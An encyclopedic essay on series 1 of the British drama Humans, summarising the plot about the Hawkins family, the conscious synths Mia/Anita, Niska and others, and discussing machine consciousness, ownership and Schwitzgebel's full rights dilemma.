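# Humans, series 1 (2015): the Hawkins family, Anita/Mia and the hidden conscious synths

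## The world of the series and what happens in it

*Humans* is a British-American television drama about lifelike household robots and a family that buys one. Channel 4 showed the eight episodes of the first series in Britain between 14 June and 2 August 2015, and the cable channel AMC began showing them in the United States on 28 June. Sam Vincent and Jonathan Brackley created the show, based on Lars Lundström's Swedish drama *Real Humans* (*Äkta människor*). They wrote six of the episodes, Joe Barton wrote the fourth, and Emily Ballou wrote the fifth.

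The robots in the series are called synths. They look human at a glance, apart from their blue-green eyes and a certain stiffness, and nearly everyone assumes they have no thoughts or feelings. The plot centers on a few conscious synths built by David Elster, a reclusive scientist. One of them, Mia, does housework for the Hawkins family in London under the name Anita, because thieves have sold her and a criminal has installed a servant's personality over her own.

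### The parallel present

Vincent and Brackley call their setting a "parallel present". In Channel 4's *Interview with Sam Vincent and Jon Brackley, writers of Humans*, Vincent described a world that looks and feels exactly like this one, except that millions of androids work in its homes and workplaces. They clean, look after the elderly and do "an endless array of menial jobs", and the economy has come to rely on them. Brackley said they had taken care not to present this world as either a utopia or a dystopia. For a family like the Hawkinses, a synth is the latest thing to own. Gemma Chan, who plays Anita, called it an "aspirational product or gadget" in Channel 4's *Gemma Chan interview for Humans*.

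Brackley said in World Screen's *Exclusive Interview* that the idea of putting the robots into an otherwise unaltered present was Lundström's, and that it might have attracted viewers who would not have watched a science fiction show. Vincent told the same interviewer that the first episodes of the two versions have a lot of similarities. Most of the characters have counterparts, and the story begins in the same direction before the versions diverge. The Swedish series, though, opens with a violent break-in by robots, while the British one opens in a dark storeroom full of switched-off synths and then shows a father who cannot keep up with the housework. The writers also gave a new story to Niska, a conscious synth whom the audience first meets as a captive in a brothel. The Swedish series had a similar character, but Vincent said that he and Brackley were curious how a synth able to think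 and feel would experience such captivity.

Viewers learn about owning a synth piecemeal, mostly from dialogue. The buyer gives a DNA sample in the shop, according to the fan site Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 1 Recap*. The sample makes the buyer the synth's primary user, the owner whose orders it must follow and to whom it reports. Everyone else in the household is a secondary user. When the family's teenage son reaches for Anita's breast in the second episode, she warns him that she will have to report any inappropriate contact to his father. A card in the packaging has the passwords for adult mode, the "18+" setting that makes a household synth available for sex.

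Other rules are built into the machine. Safety code stops a synth from harming a person. The police call this code Asimov blocks, after the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. A synth may lie only if a human life is in grave or immediate danger and a deception is more likely than the truth to keep that person from harm, a rule Anita recites in the third episode. A synth also has an anti-theft chip in the back of its neck. Tampering with any of this is a crime, and a black market of thieves, dealers and "head crackers" (people who break into synths' software) makes money from it.

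The law treats synths as property. The police can order an owner to hand over a faulty one for recycling, and a theatre can turn one away. Some people live with synths they do not control. The health service assigns one elderly man a nursing synth named Vera, but he is not her primary user, and Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 2 Recap* (2018) notes that he cannot send her back unless she develops a fault.

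### The people and the synths

Laura Hawkins (Katherine Parkinson) is a lawyer, the main earner in her family and often away from home. Her husband Joe (Tom Goodman-Hill) works for a packing company where he is one of the few humans left. He buys a synth while she is away, without asking her. Goodman-Hill explained in Channel 4's *Interview with Tom Goodman-Hill for Humans* that Joe thinks he and his wife might find time to talk if the synth does the washing and cooking.

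The Hawkinses have three children. Mattie, the eldest, is a gifted programmer whose computing grade has dropped from an A to a D because she sees no point in training for years to do work that a synth will soon be able to learn in seconds. Toby, her teenage brother, is infatuated with the family's new synth. Sophie, the youngest, names the synth Anita after a friend who has moved away, and loves her at once.

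David Elster died before the story begins. He left behind a son, Leo (Colin Morgan), and the conscious synths Mia (Chan), Niska (Emily Berrington), Max (Ivanno Jeremiah) and Fred (Sope Dirisu). The rest of the world believes Leo died as a boy. He and the four synths live in hiding as a family.

George Millican (William Hurt) once worked with Elster on the early synths. He is now a widower whose memory is failing after a stroke, and he hides his worn-out synth Odi (Will Tudor) from the authorities because Odi remembers George's life with his wife. His caseworker forces a replacement, Vera, on him. Detectives Pete Drummond (Neil Maskell) and Karen Voss (Ruth Bradley) investigate crimes involving synths. Pete loathes synths, above all Simon, the handsome medical synth that an insurance company has lent to his injured wife, Jill.

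Edwin Hobb (Danny Webb) is an artificial intelligence researcher with government connections. Synth manufacturers have paid him for years to look for conscious synths. When he finally has one to examine, he tells them that it is the Singularity, the point at which machines can improve and reproduce themselves without human help. He reasons that if Elster could make some synths conscious, somebody could make all of them conscious, and that conscious synths will not want to be slaves.

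### Episodes 1 to 4: the search

The events begin five weeks before Joe goes shopping, in a flashback. Leo and the four synths are walking through a wood. Leo tells Mia, Niska and Fred to make camp and recharge, and takes Max with him to find fuel. While Leo and Max are gone, two men knock out the recharging synths and carry them off. Fred ends up working as a gardener and Niska ends up in the brothel. Mia goes to a head cracker, Silas Capek, who remembers her well because she kicked and fought him. He wiped her system and gave her a new personality to sell her, and she reached the shop as new stock.

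The episodes suggest that Niska was sold to the brothel after the kidnapping in the wood, though some accounts of the series say Leo hid her there. In the third episode, Karen tells her chief that the brothel bought Niska from "junkers" a few weeks earlier, according to Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 3 Recap* (2018). Leo finds Niska at the brothel in the first episode but leaves her there, telling her she must wait because Fred has not turned up for the escape and they all need to go together. (Hobb has caught Fred.) She later turns on Leo for leaving her, and tells him that he would not have left a human woman in such a place.

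Laura Hawkins distrusts Anita from the first evening, and small oddities in Anita's behaviour keep giving her reason to. The first episode ends with Anita carrying the sleeping Sophie out of the house and down the street. The next morning Laura finds Sophie in different pyjamas and the old pair wet. Anita denies taking her out. By the end of the second episode Laura has decided to return Anita to the shop.

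Toby cycles after the car carrying Anita and swerves into the path of a van. Anita jumps out and takes the impact in his place, and the family keeps her. One night Mattie connects Anita to a laptop to find out what is wrong with her, and for a few seconds a frightened voice begs for help. Mattie posts the file she copied from Anita's head on a hackers' forum and asks what it is.

Leo and Max have been following Mia's trail through the black market. Capek tells them what he did to her but wants to keep Max as part payment of another man's debt, and Leo is badly hurt in the fight that follows. Max gets him into a public toilet, pulls a wire from the wound in his side and connects it to a light socket. This revives Leo, who is part synth although he bleeds red.

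Max's online search then finds Mattie's file, and in the fourth episode the two of them meet her in a café. She has described herself on the forum as a large man of forty. They ask for Mia, but Mattie has never heard of anyone called Mia, so she gets scared and slips away.

Max has also noticed a section of the file that Elster planted. They take it to George, who knows his old colleague's habit of leaving secret messages in his work. He finds a separate program inside a picture and says it is "for a synth mind to experience". He asks who his visitors are, and when Leo tells him, George answers that Leo died. Back in the abandoned bar where they are squatting, Leo runs the program through a port in his own side, sees a great tree, and concludes that his father hid the key to consciousness in their heads. They could use it to make other synths conscious, but he believes it needs all five of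 them.

By episode 4, Hobb is looking for four synths and a young man. In the finale he links exactly five together: Mia, Niska, Max, Fred and Leo, though there turns out to be a sixth. Den of Geek's *Humans Episode 4 Review* counted five synths, but the number fits better if Leo is one of the five.

Niska escapes in the second episode without waiting for rescue. She kills a client who wants her to play a frightened child, cuts the chip out of her neck and walks out. She wears coloured contact lenses to pass as human. She accepts a phone from Leo and Max but refuses to rejoin them. When a man takes her home from a bar, she suspects him of cheating on someone and picks up a knife, but she leaves him unharmed when she realises that the toys in his flat are his daughter's. In the fourth episode she attacks the crowd at a "smash club", where customers pay to beat synths to pieces, and takes a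 police officer hostage to get past Hobb's men. Meanwhile, Leo reaches her by phone to tell her about the program.

Nearly every household in the story also suffers in the fourth episode. Joe, alone for an evening, switches on Anita's adult mode, has sex with her, and orders her to delete the record. A technician finds that Anita, supposedly new, is at least 14 years old. Metawitches' *Humans Season 1 Episode 4 Recap* (2018) points out that Odi, whom everybody treats as an antique, is six. Joe now wants to get rid of Anita, but Laura wants to know who she was before the family bought her.

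George has crashed his car on an outing with Odi and left him hiding in the woods. Pete has been suspended for throwing a reporter down a flight of stairs. His wife asks him to leave when he comes home, and Karen offers him her sofa. The last scene reveals that Karen is a synth. She locks her bedroom door, reaches down her throat and pulls out a bag containing the day's food and drink.

### Episodes 5 to 7: the Elster history

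Niska's face is now all over the news, which reports that she is the first synth to commit murder. She goes to stay with George, who talks with her about consciousness and his years with Elster. After somebody finds Odi in the woods, Pete searches George's house but doesn't find Niska. He then goes to a rally of We Are People, the movement that opposes synths and the loss of human jobs to them.

Joe's family outvotes him on getting rid of Anita, but he calls the recyclers anyway, so Mattie drives Anita to Leo and Max. Leo tries for two and a half hours to bring Mia back, according to Wherever I Look's *Humans Season 1 Episode 5 Overview Review with Spoilers*, but fails. While searching Anita's logs for traces of an older self, Mattie finds the record of adult mode and blames Toby. Toby takes the blame to protect his father. Joe then confesses to Laura, who sends him away in a taxi.

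Since the third episode, Joe has suspected that the "Tom" Laura will not discuss is a lover. In the sixth, Laura tells Mattie that Tom was her younger brother. He died in an accident when he and Laura were children, and their mother held Laura responsible. Soon after this conversation, Mia surfaces in the car, gasping for breath. Before Anita returns, Mia tells Laura that she too has lost someone, an adopted son, and gives Mattie a hint about how to get her back.

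Leo, the adopted son, tells the story while plugged into a television so that the others can watch his memories, a device that Frame Rated's *HUMANS* calls "rather nifty". His mother, Beatrice, became mentally ill when he was small, and doctors confined her to a psychiatric ward. David Elster built Mia, the first of the conscious synths, to look after the boy, and she became a mother to him. Elster then built Max, Fred and Niska as his brothers and sister. When Leo was twelve, Beatrice escaped from the ward, and a car carrying her and Leo went into a lake. Mia swam down and brought Leo to the surface, but too late. Elster revived his son by putting synth parts into his brain and body.

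This explains the underwater flashbacks that have troubled Anita since the first episode. It also shows that Mia was a mother to Leo, not his lover, as the series had encouraged viewers to guess by having him say that they love each other. Frame Rated's reviewer found this change refreshing, and thought the glimpses of Elster at work showed a man less benevolent than viewers had assumed.

The seventh episode reveals that Elster had built one more conscious synth, Karen, to replace his dead wife. Leo and the other synths rejected her. Elster told them he had destroyed her, and then killed himself. Leo and the synths went into hiding, believing she no longer existed. But she had survived and was living under a stolen identity as a police officer, and her work now included hunting them.

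By now Leo and Max have come to the Hawkins house, where Leo finally restores Mia. The two soon leave to meet Fred, who has escaped from Hobb's laboratory. Joe, who has just made peace with Laura, calls the authorities. Hobb and the police corner Leo and Max on a bridge, and Max, who is almost out of power, sacrifices himself so that Leo can escape.

Karen sleeps with Pete and then tells him she is a synth, and he runs. She goes to George's house and asks Niska to kill her. When Niska refuses, Karen draws a gun, and the shots hit Vera and George. Niska has to flee before the police come, so Odi sits with George as he dies and tells him that his wife is waiting in the next room.

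Leo and Fred recover Max's body and carry it to the Hawkins house, where Niska joins them. Humans and synths share the house for most of an episode. Fred plays football with Joe and Toby, and Sophie teaches Niska to play with dolls. Nobody can wake Max. Then a policewoman calls to follow up Joe's report, and the television news shows footage of Niska at the smash club. Laura tells the synths to leave. They plead for time to save Max, but she refuses. Leo is fetching his bag when Karen arrives with Hobb and armed police, who arrest everyone.

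### The finale

Hobb links Leo, Mia, Niska, Max and Fred to extract the consciousness program, believing that together they hold all of it. The attempt fails because Karen also carries part of it. He changes Fred's code so that Fred must obey him, and plans to destroy the others.

The police have taken every electronic device in the Hawkins house, including Mattie's laptop, which still holds a copy of some of Leo's memories. Pete arrives and helps the family steal it back. He, Mattie and Toby send the recorded memories from a café to Laura, who is with Hobb. She threatens to give them to the press, which would reveal to the public that conscious synths exist. Hobb, who has worked to keep that secret, lets the captives go.

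Hobb can still follow them through Fred. The police catch up soon after the reunion with the family, and the whole group flees to an abandoned church, where Leo finds that he cannot remove the code Hobb has put into Fred. Leo then unexpectedly rings Karen. She leaves Hobb and comes to the church with the last part the program needs to run. But she means to corrupt the program so that nobody can ever make another synth like her, and Mia stops her when she tries.

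The group argues over what to do with the finished program. In the end Niska saves it to a hard drive, which she gives to Laura. Elsewhere in the church, Laura finally tells Joe about Tom.

Karen then walks away from the church and meets Pete, and they go off together without much enthusiasm. Mia says goodbye to the Hawkinses, who go home, and leaves with Leo and Max. Fred, whom Hobb can track, does not go with them. Niska has chosen to travel alone. In the last scene she is on a train with a second copy of the program, which she has kept for herself. According to Channel 4's *Humans series 2*, she is still at large with it when the story resumes several months later.

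## How the series tells a conscious synth from an unconscious one

In *Humans*, a synth is conscious if it has feelings and a point of view of its own. It can be afraid or lonely, and it cares what happens to it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. In the sixth episode, Leo similarly describes Mia as a synth who could think and feel like a human.

Some synths in the series are intelligent, behave like humans and have memories without being conscious in this sense. Ordinary synths can do skilled work and pass for human at a glance, and in adult mode they also imitate feelings. Anita simulates pleasure when Joe has sex with her, but the camera closes in on her eyes, which stare blankly upwards, as Wächter points out in *Mehr als nur Frühstück ans Bett* (2024), a German article on the series. George's synth Odi has years of memories but shows no sign of a mind.

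*The Robot as Other*, a Sartrean study of the series, groups emotions with individuality and free will as characteristics of human consciousness. But free will can't be part of the definition here, because Hobb's code forces Fred to obey and nothing suggests that he stops feeling when it does. Similarly, Mia can barely speak for most of her time as Anita.

Near the end of the first episode, a television interviewer asks a scientist whether synths will ever think and feel. *Robots as Imagined in the Television Series Humans* (Wicclair, 2018) quotes part of his reply: "How would we even know if we succeeded?" The scientist mentions love, fear, anger, fallible memory and dreams, then dismisses the idea, saying synths are just machines. As he talks, the picture cuts to Niska with a client in the brothel, her eyes wide open, and viewers can see that he is wrong. His question is still a fair one,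 and the Hawkinses spend the next five episodes trying to answer it about Anita.

### The signs of Mia

The first sign of a conscious synth comes before the family appears, when one synth in the opening storeroom scene looks up at the moon. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Humans: Review: Series 1 Episode 1* notes that viewers later realise it was Anita. She stares at the moon again at the Hawkins house, which the review site Queer Horror Movies counts among the moments when she seems more introspective than the people she works for. Looking at the moon has no use for a household robot, but a sceptical owner could call it a fault, in which the synth has failed to go on standby and its eyes have settled on the brightest thing in view.

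Anita also takes an unusual interest in Sophie. She gazes at a photograph of Laura holding Sophie as a small child, and she watches Sophie sleep. In the second episode she comforts the frightened girl despite a ban on contact. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Humans: Review: Series 1 Episode 2* treats this as a synth breaking its programming because it is the right thing to do. The owner could put most of this down to a childcare routine, since a nanny is supposed to check on a sleeping child. The night-time walk with Sophie and Anita's denial of it, which seems to break the rule on lying, are harder to explain that way. The owner would have to blame them on a serious fault.

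In the third episode, Anita steps in front of a van to save Toby. This is the most dramatic sign of consciousness and probably the weakest. The A.V. Club pointed out that Anita ignored a direct order from Laura, the only adult among her secondary users, but a manufacturer might well want a synth to put a child's life above an order. The rule on lying already puts human safety above honesty, and a similar rule could put it above obedience.

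A quieter scene in that episode is better evidence. Sophie wants Anita to put her to bed, but Anita persuades her to ask her mother, Laura, so that Laura will not be sad. Anita has worked out how Laura feels and acted on it, even though this makes her a little less central to Sophie. In Channel 4's interview, Gemma Chan described Anita as "a bit more perceptive" than other people's synths. A sceptic could answer that software for family life ought to track everyone's moods, and that perceptiveness is a kind of intelligence.

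Anita gives stronger evidence of consciousness during Mattie's laptop test, when she seizes Mattie's wrist and says "I'm here, help me". A safety or childcare routine would not produce this plea, but leftover code might. Anita is second-hand, and Mattie could have triggered a fragment of an earlier personality that no longer exists. Leo, who loves Mia, reaches a similar conclusion in the fifth episode. After failing to bring her back, he decides that Anita's software has erased her and that only an echo remains, according to Queer Horror Movies.

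The last sign, Mia's gasp in the car, proves him wrong. While Laura talks about her brother, the camera moves slowly towards Anita in the back seat. Frame Rated found the long shot creepy, partly because both women have forgotten that anyone else is there. An echo might cry for help, but it would not follow a conversation, pick out what it had in common with the speaker and give instructions for its own rescue, as Mia does.

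By this point the owner has used a fault, a childcare routine, a safety rule and leftover code to explain Anita's behaviour, while Mia's presence alone explains all of it. The owner can still say that the leftover code is a complete working program with Mia's memories and habits, but that it feels nothing. The owner would then be accepting that Mia exists and denying only that she is conscious.

### Is Anita anyone?

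If all these signs belong to Mia, Anita may be only a set of servant's manners running on a body in which Mia is trapped. The scene in the car supports this. Anita was the one sitting there when Laura spoke, but Mia's remark to Laura makes sense only if Mia heard what she said, so Mia seems to have been listening. After Joe has switched adult mode off, the camera stays on Anita's face and the music darkens, and Wächter takes this to mean that the experience stays with her in some way.

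On this reading, restoring Mia is a rescue and nobody loses by it. The reading also changes what the family has done. Joe thought he was using an appliance, but inside it was a woman who could not refuse him. Frame Rated noticed that the news disgusts Toby, who had always treated Anita as a real girl without suspecting that there was one, and wondered whether some of his anger at his father was aimed at himself. Den of Geek's *Humans Episode Five Review* suggested that the writers delayed Mia's return for this reason. While Anita is still an "un-enlightened" synth, Joe can think of his confession as a small one, though Laura hears it as adultery.

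The plot mostly leaves unexplored the possibility that Anita has a point of view of her own, however thin. She has a name, a manner and several weeks of life with the Hawkinses, and Sophie loves her. If she does have a point of view, bringing Mia back would push it aside, much as the head cracker pushed Mia's aside. The evidence for this is weak, because Mia's presence better explains whatever Anita does that an ordinary synth would not. But the Hawkinses can't test it, since Anita and Mia share a face, a voice and a body. Some of what Sophie loves in Anita, such as her cheerful and endless availability, belongs to the imposed Anita persona rather than to Mia.

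### Odi, Karen, Leo and Niska

Odi is the best case against using memory to judge whether a synth is conscious. Elrick (2022), in *Humanising the Inhuman*, calls him a repository for George's memories of his late wife and argues that George treats him as a son. But viewers can be sure only of George's affection. Odi repeats what he has stored, sometimes at the wrong moment, and he is breaking down. The scientist in the first episode says that human memory is fallible and asks how anyone could teach a computer to forget. Odi does forget, but only in the way a damaged disk loses data. What he tells the dying George about his wife sounds merciful, but it could equally be an old recording that happens to fit the moment.

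George's nursing synth Vera is a similar but smaller puzzle. She tells Pete that Niska is not in George's house when Niska is hiding there with a pair of scissors. Queer Horror Movies asked whether the lie shows slight sentience or whether Vera is just able to lie for her owner. George is not her primary user, but she may not need his order, because the rule that lets synths lie to keep people from harm would apply with a killer in the house.

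Karen, by contrast, passes as human, so nobody at the police station asks whether she has feelings. When Pete learns that she is a synth, he dismisses weeks of evidence that she feels things, although her behaviour has not changed. Her wish to die, and later to stop anyone making another synth like her, is hard to explain if she is unconscious.

Leo is a human with synth parts in his brain, and nobody who knows this doubts that he has feelings. So such parts do not by themselves rule out consciousness, though a sceptic can say that his feelings come from the part of his brain that is still human. Leo himself has no interest in the boundary between human and machine. In the finale, he pleads with Karen for Max's life, saying that "Max is a machine, but he's got more humanity than anyone" (quoted in Wicclair).

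Niska can switch off her pain, and Leo has advised her to do so while she is in the brothel. She refuses because she believes she was made to feel. She regards the pain as part of herself and keeps it on even though she suffers every night. If it were only a damage signal, as the ability to switch it off might suggest, she would have no reason to keep it on.

Niska argues the point with George when she hides in his house, and in the fifth episode they debate the difference between existing and living. George also learns that consciousness takes only 17,000 lines of code, which seems to him very little for the whole of human experience. Vincent and Brackley told Den of Geek that they had cut philosophical lines that no character had an honest reason to say ("Our ordinary family aren't going to start riffing on Descartes"), but that George and the synths could speak a little more freely.

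Niska's two most important remarks, as quoted by Den of Geek, are that "Experience is entirely subjective" and that "True consciousness is not possible without suffering". If the first is right, neither she nor George can ever check what the other feels. The second is a poor test, because suffering is itself an experience, and an observer who cannot detect experience cannot detect suffering. It also fits Niska, whose creator abused her, better than it fits Max, who is trusting and gentle and takes pleasure in watching a family on some swings. George hears her out with what the reviewer calls the patient smile of a professor, and he treats her as someone worth arguing with even though he has no proof that she is conscious.

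### Behaviour as evidence

The case for taking the conscious synths at their word has three steps:

1. The conscious synths behave as beings with feelings behave. They grieve, take risks for one another, bear grudges and ask for help.
2. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so behaviour is the main evidence that anyone has of them.
3. If behaviour is good evidence of feelings in people, it should count as evidence in synths too, unless there is a relevant difference between them.

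Most viewers will grant the first two, so the argument depends on whether there is such a difference. The obvious candidate is that engineers design synths to resemble people, whereas people did not design one another to seem conscious. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a robot built to mimic human speech. It says it has a rich emotional life, but it may have no more inner experience than a toaster. He adds that people may be too ready to see minds in things that have eyes or seem to speak and emote. Adult mode shows that this worry applies to synths. A manufacturer can sell the appearance of feeling, so that appearance is weak evidence that a synth feels anything.

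Mia's signs of consciousness conflict with her programming. The head cracker installed a personality meant to make her pass as an ordinary servant. Nobody selling a domestic synth wants it to stare at the moon or beg a teenager for help, so commercial imitation of consciousness can't explain why Anita does these things. The conscious synths also hide their feelings to avoid capture, whereas a machine built to win sympathy would display them.

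I think this reply works against imitation programmed by the manufacturer, but not against imitation programmed by Elster. Behaviour that conflicts with Anita's program is consistent with Mia's, which Elster wrote. He wanted a mother for his son, and he might have settled for a program that imitated one very well.

The series soon shows viewers that some synths are conscious, through Mia's underwater flashbacks, a scene of the synths living freely in the woods, and close-ups that encourage sympathy for Niska. Chan told Channel 4 that every actor playing a synth first spent weeks at "Synth School" with a movement director, Dan O'Neill, learning one economical way of standing, sitting and turning. Because the synths otherwise move alike, viewers can take a small departure from that style as a sign of consciousness. Laura sees only these departures and can't tell which ones are significant.

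The writers were less forthcoming when Den of Geek asked them, during the first run, how they wrote a synth's mental life. They answered that "some don't have mental lives, and some do. Maybe. Or not." They apologised and said they were avoiding spoilers, so they may have been protecting the plot more than stating a philosophical position. Still, their answer leaves a little room for doubt about whether Odi and Vera are conscious.

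### Laura's dilemma

In the first episode, Laura tells Sophie that a synth has no emotions because it is just a machine, and she calls Anita "it". Elrick notes that Laura switches to "she" before the episode ends. In the fifth, Laura is appalled when Joe calls Anita a sex toy. "She lives in our house. She looks after our children", she says, and adds that Anita saved their son. Wicclair observes that Laura still denies that synths without sentience have rights, yet does not consider Anita a mere machine. The reasons she gives Joe are about what Anita has done for the family and what the family therefore owes her, not about whether Anita is conscious.

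Laura's position closely fits what Schwitzgebel calls the full rights dilemma, which arises when a machine has debatable personhood. This means it is reasonable to think that the machine deserves the moral consideration owed to a human and also reasonable to think that it falls far short. Refusing such a machine rights may mean enslaving or killing a person, while granting it rights may mean sacrificing real human interests for something that has no interests. Schwitzgebel's list of science fiction that imagines the enslavement or killing of such persons includes *Star Trek* and *Black Mirror* but not *Humans*, so the comparison with Laura is not his.

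Schwitzgebel illustrates the first danger with a machine that costs $10 a month to run and has a 15 percent chance of being a person. Deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription would be like rolling a die to win the subscription, knowing that somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on one. Joe takes a similar gamble when he calls the recyclers about Anita. He is nearly certain that she is a thing, but Schwitzgebel considers near-certainty only a partial excuse.

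In the seventh episode, Laura knows that the synths are conscious but turns them out because sheltering them would put her children at risk. Her decision shows that a family who knows a synth is conscious must still decide how much to give up for it, as they would for a human stranger.

Schwitzgebel also says that debatable personhood depends on who is asking and what they can know. In the third episode, Anita's personhood is debatable for the Hawkinses but hardly so for the audience. Laura's doubt ends because Mia speaks to her in the car. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect doubts about real machines to be resolved this way, because he thinks theorists will keep disagreeing about what consciousness requires. He also expects many intermediate cases, with some human capacities but not others, whereas most synths in the series are either fully conscious or not conscious at all.

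Wächter sees a drawback in this clear division between conscious and unconscious synths. She argues that, over its three series, *Humans* bases its case for equal treatment solely on synths thinking and feeling as humans do, and so never really explores what people might owe to a being that is different from them. Laura's answer to Joe in the fifth episode is an exception, because she defends Anita without knowing that Mia exists.

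## Ownership, obedience and who may control a conscious machine

Someone who is sure that Mia is conscious must still decide who, if anyone, may control her. People in the series control synths by owning them and by rewriting their minds. In the finale, they also have to decide what to do with the program that could make other synths conscious.

### Ownership and adult mode

The rules of ownership mostly protect the owner. When Toby reaches for Anita, she doesn't object for her own sake. She only warns him that she will have to tell his father, Joe, as if Toby had misused Joe's property. The warning stops Toby, but it could not have stopped Joe, because he is the person she reports to. As Toby leaves, he asks why they had to make her so attractive. Wächter finds an echo of victim-blaming in this, but also a fair question about the people who designed her.

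Joe tells Laura that he bought Anita "to get you back", not to replace her, according to the quotation on IMDb. By the fourth episode, though, Laura has repeatedly turned down sex and he suspects her of an affair. He switches on Anita's adult mode and asks what happens now, and she replies that it is whatever he wants. Wächter argues that Anita's consent is built into her function. Joe therefore learns nothing from her answer, since she could not have given a different one. Mia might have refused, but she had no way to speak. Joe is less to blame because he did not know she was there, but his ignorance does not mean that she agreed.

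A few minutes later in the same episode, Mattie is at a party where a boy wants to undress the host's synth. The synth warns him that she must report inappropriate touching, so he switches her off and starts to carry her upstairs. Mattie stops him and asks whether he thinks it is normal to rape an unconscious woman. When he answers that the synth is not a real woman, she asks why he wants to have sex with it, then. Her complaint is about what the boys are learning to enjoy, and she does not claim that the synth can feel anything. She does not know that her father has just done something similar at home.

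Once the family learns that Joe used Mia's body for sex, they treat it as a matter between him and Laura. Joe is still Mia's legal owner when Leo restores her in the sixth episode.

An owner can have a synth destroyed even if the rest of the household wants to keep it, as Joe's family wants to keep Anita. The first series contains little challenge to the law that allows this. In the fourth episode, Laura meets a client who believes synths can feel and deserve rights. The idea intrigues her, but no court considers it until the second series.

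### Rewriting a mind

An owner has to keep giving orders, whereas a programmer can change a synth so that it cannot disobey. The head cracker who installed Anita took away Mia's voice, her name and control of her movements. This suited the thieves, because a buyer would see only an ordinary servant. Judging by the scene in the car, Mia could still hear what people said around her.

Hobb has in effect made himself Fred's primary user, but he leaves Fred's personality alone, and Fred still knows who he is and hates Hobb. To prove that his software works, Hobb calls Fred over and orders Fred to choke him. Fred reaches out but cannot take hold of Hobb's neck, according to the film and television site The Take. The government officials Hobb works for approve his plan.

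The demonstration is a good test of safety because Fred can't hurt Hobb, even though he wants to and has been ordered to. It is a poorer test of obedience, since he fails to carry out the order. Asimov's fictional robots likewise must obey people except when obeying would injure someone. An ordinary synth with working Asimov blocks would presumably have stopped too, but unlike Fred, it couldn't resent being stopped.

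Fred has escaped from Hobb, but Hobb's code also lets him track Fred, so Fred can stay free only while he is switched off. The others leave him that way in the basement of the church. The Geekiary's *Humans 1×08 Review* calls this a strange way to treat him, but concedes that Hobb would find Fred if they turned him on and would probably visit the Hawkins house as well.

### Hobb's case for synths that feel and obey

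Hobb wants to build more synths like the altered Fred, able to think and feel but with no free will. Much of his reasoning comes from his speech about the Singularity, as IMDb quotes it:

1. The world is close to depending on synth labour.
2. Elster's conscious synths are physically no different from the others.
3. Whatever made them conscious could therefore make every synth conscious.
4. Conscious synths would not want to go on being slaves.
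5. People will therefore lose the labour they depend on, unless conscious synths are unable to refuse.

The first three steps are reasonable in the world of the series. The fourth is probably true, but the fifth does not follow from it. Free people still work, and Hobb ignores the possibility that free synths might too, for pay or because they like the job. Mia is fond of the Hawkins children and might well have agreed to look after them if anyone had asked her.

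This argument also doesn't by itself justify Hobb's plan to make conscious servants. If conscious synths are so dangerous, the obvious response is to destroy the program and make sure nobody builds more. Hobb would also have to show that feelings make a servant more useful. He might point to Anita, who notices when Laura is sad, but the sceptic would say that noticing a person's mood may only take intelligence.

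Fred objects that Hobb would make synths slaves by giving them feelings and taking away their freedom to act on them. Hobb can't easily dispute the word, since he has used it himself. Slavery wrongs people by using them against their will, and Hobb's code leaves Fred's will intact but stops him from acting on it. People would be safer around Fred, but he would be worse off than a human slave, who can at least try to run away or fight back.

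Hobb could reply that a later version need not hate him, and that a synth built to be happy obeying would not be forced to do anything it minded. Fred's objection doesn't fully answer this, and David Elster may have done something similar. PopOptiq's *Humans, Season One, “Episode Seven”* assumes that Elster programmed both Mia and Karen to love Leo. Leo disagrees about Mia. In the last episode of the third series, which Wächter cites, he says that she did not have to love him but did. If PopOptiq is right, Elster also decided in advance what a feeling being would care about. But he left Mia able to make her own decisions, including some he might not have liked, and Hobb does not intend to give his synths that freedom.

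### The quarrel over the program

Karen, whom Elster's family rejected, wants to stop any other synth from becoming conscious because she believes consciousness brings suffering. Leo has spent much of the series hoping to make other synths conscious, and PopOptiq called him her biggest adversary.

When the six of them link their minds in the church, they find themselves around a tree. As they touch it, they relive the worst moments of their lives. The A.V. Club lists Niska's captivity, Max shutting down in the river and the vehicle hitting Mia. Karen is using these memories to shut them down, while Mattie watches the program begin to corrupt. According to Wherever I Look, Mia gets through to Karen by showing her what she is doing to Leo and suggesting that he could come to love her.

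Karen's argument against making more synths conscious is better than her methods suggest. An ordinary synth does not want to be conscious, or want anything else, so leaving it that way wrongs nobody. Making it conscious would expose it to the kind of life Niska had in the brothel. But Karen is also prepared to shut down synths who are already conscious and want to live. Max and Mia have suffered too, and neither has concluded that it would be better not to be conscious.

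With the program complete, Leo could start waking synths at once, but nobody is in a hurry. Wherever I Look notes that even Niska talks about waiting, and Frame Rated says everyone agrees to keep the program secret for now. Mia has saved it from Karen but does not press the others to use it. Waiting makes sense while synths are still property, because waking them all now would create millions of conscious beings whose owners could legally have them recycled.

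Niska gives a copy to Laura. The choice is surprising because Laura turned the synths out of her house in the previous episode, though she has since forced Hobb to let them go. The gift shows that Niska now trusts a human, despite having more reason than the other synths to hate people. It also gives a human some say in the decision. Niska doesn't rely on Laura entirely, and keeps a second copy for herself. In the first episode of the second series, she stops waiting and uploads it.

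### Niska, Vera and the fear of free synths

People who fear free synths can point to Niska, who strangles a client in the second episode. For weeks the brothel has kept her locked in a room where clients rape her. The man she kills had attacked her for refusing to act frightened and told her that she belonged to him for the next hour. On her way out, she holds a knife to the throat of the woman who runs the brothel. Martell quotes her parting words in *‘Humans’ Thinks About Gender, Power, and Technology*: "Everything your men do to us, they want to do to you."

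Niska killed a man who was assaulting her, and few people would blame a human captive for defending herself in the same way. She was perhaps strong enough to hold him off without killing him. But she had nobody to call for help, because the brothel legally owned her and the man had paid.

The man from the bar is a more troubling case because he has done nothing to Niska. She spares him, which shows that she can change her mind in response to evidence, but he nearly dies over a misunderstanding.

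At the smash club, Niska attacks the customers with a baseball bat. As far as anyone knows, the synths they are beating can't feel it, so she is hurting people to protect objects. She does not see it that way, because the customers would be just as happy to beat her.

Niska becomes less violent once she has people to talk to. She refuses to kill Karen, even though Karen asks her to. At the Hawkins house, she and Sophie get on badly at first because Niska is grim and Sophie is cheerful. They become friends when Sophie decides that synths need freedom too. The footage from the smash club is on television the same day and helps persuade Laura to make the synths leave.

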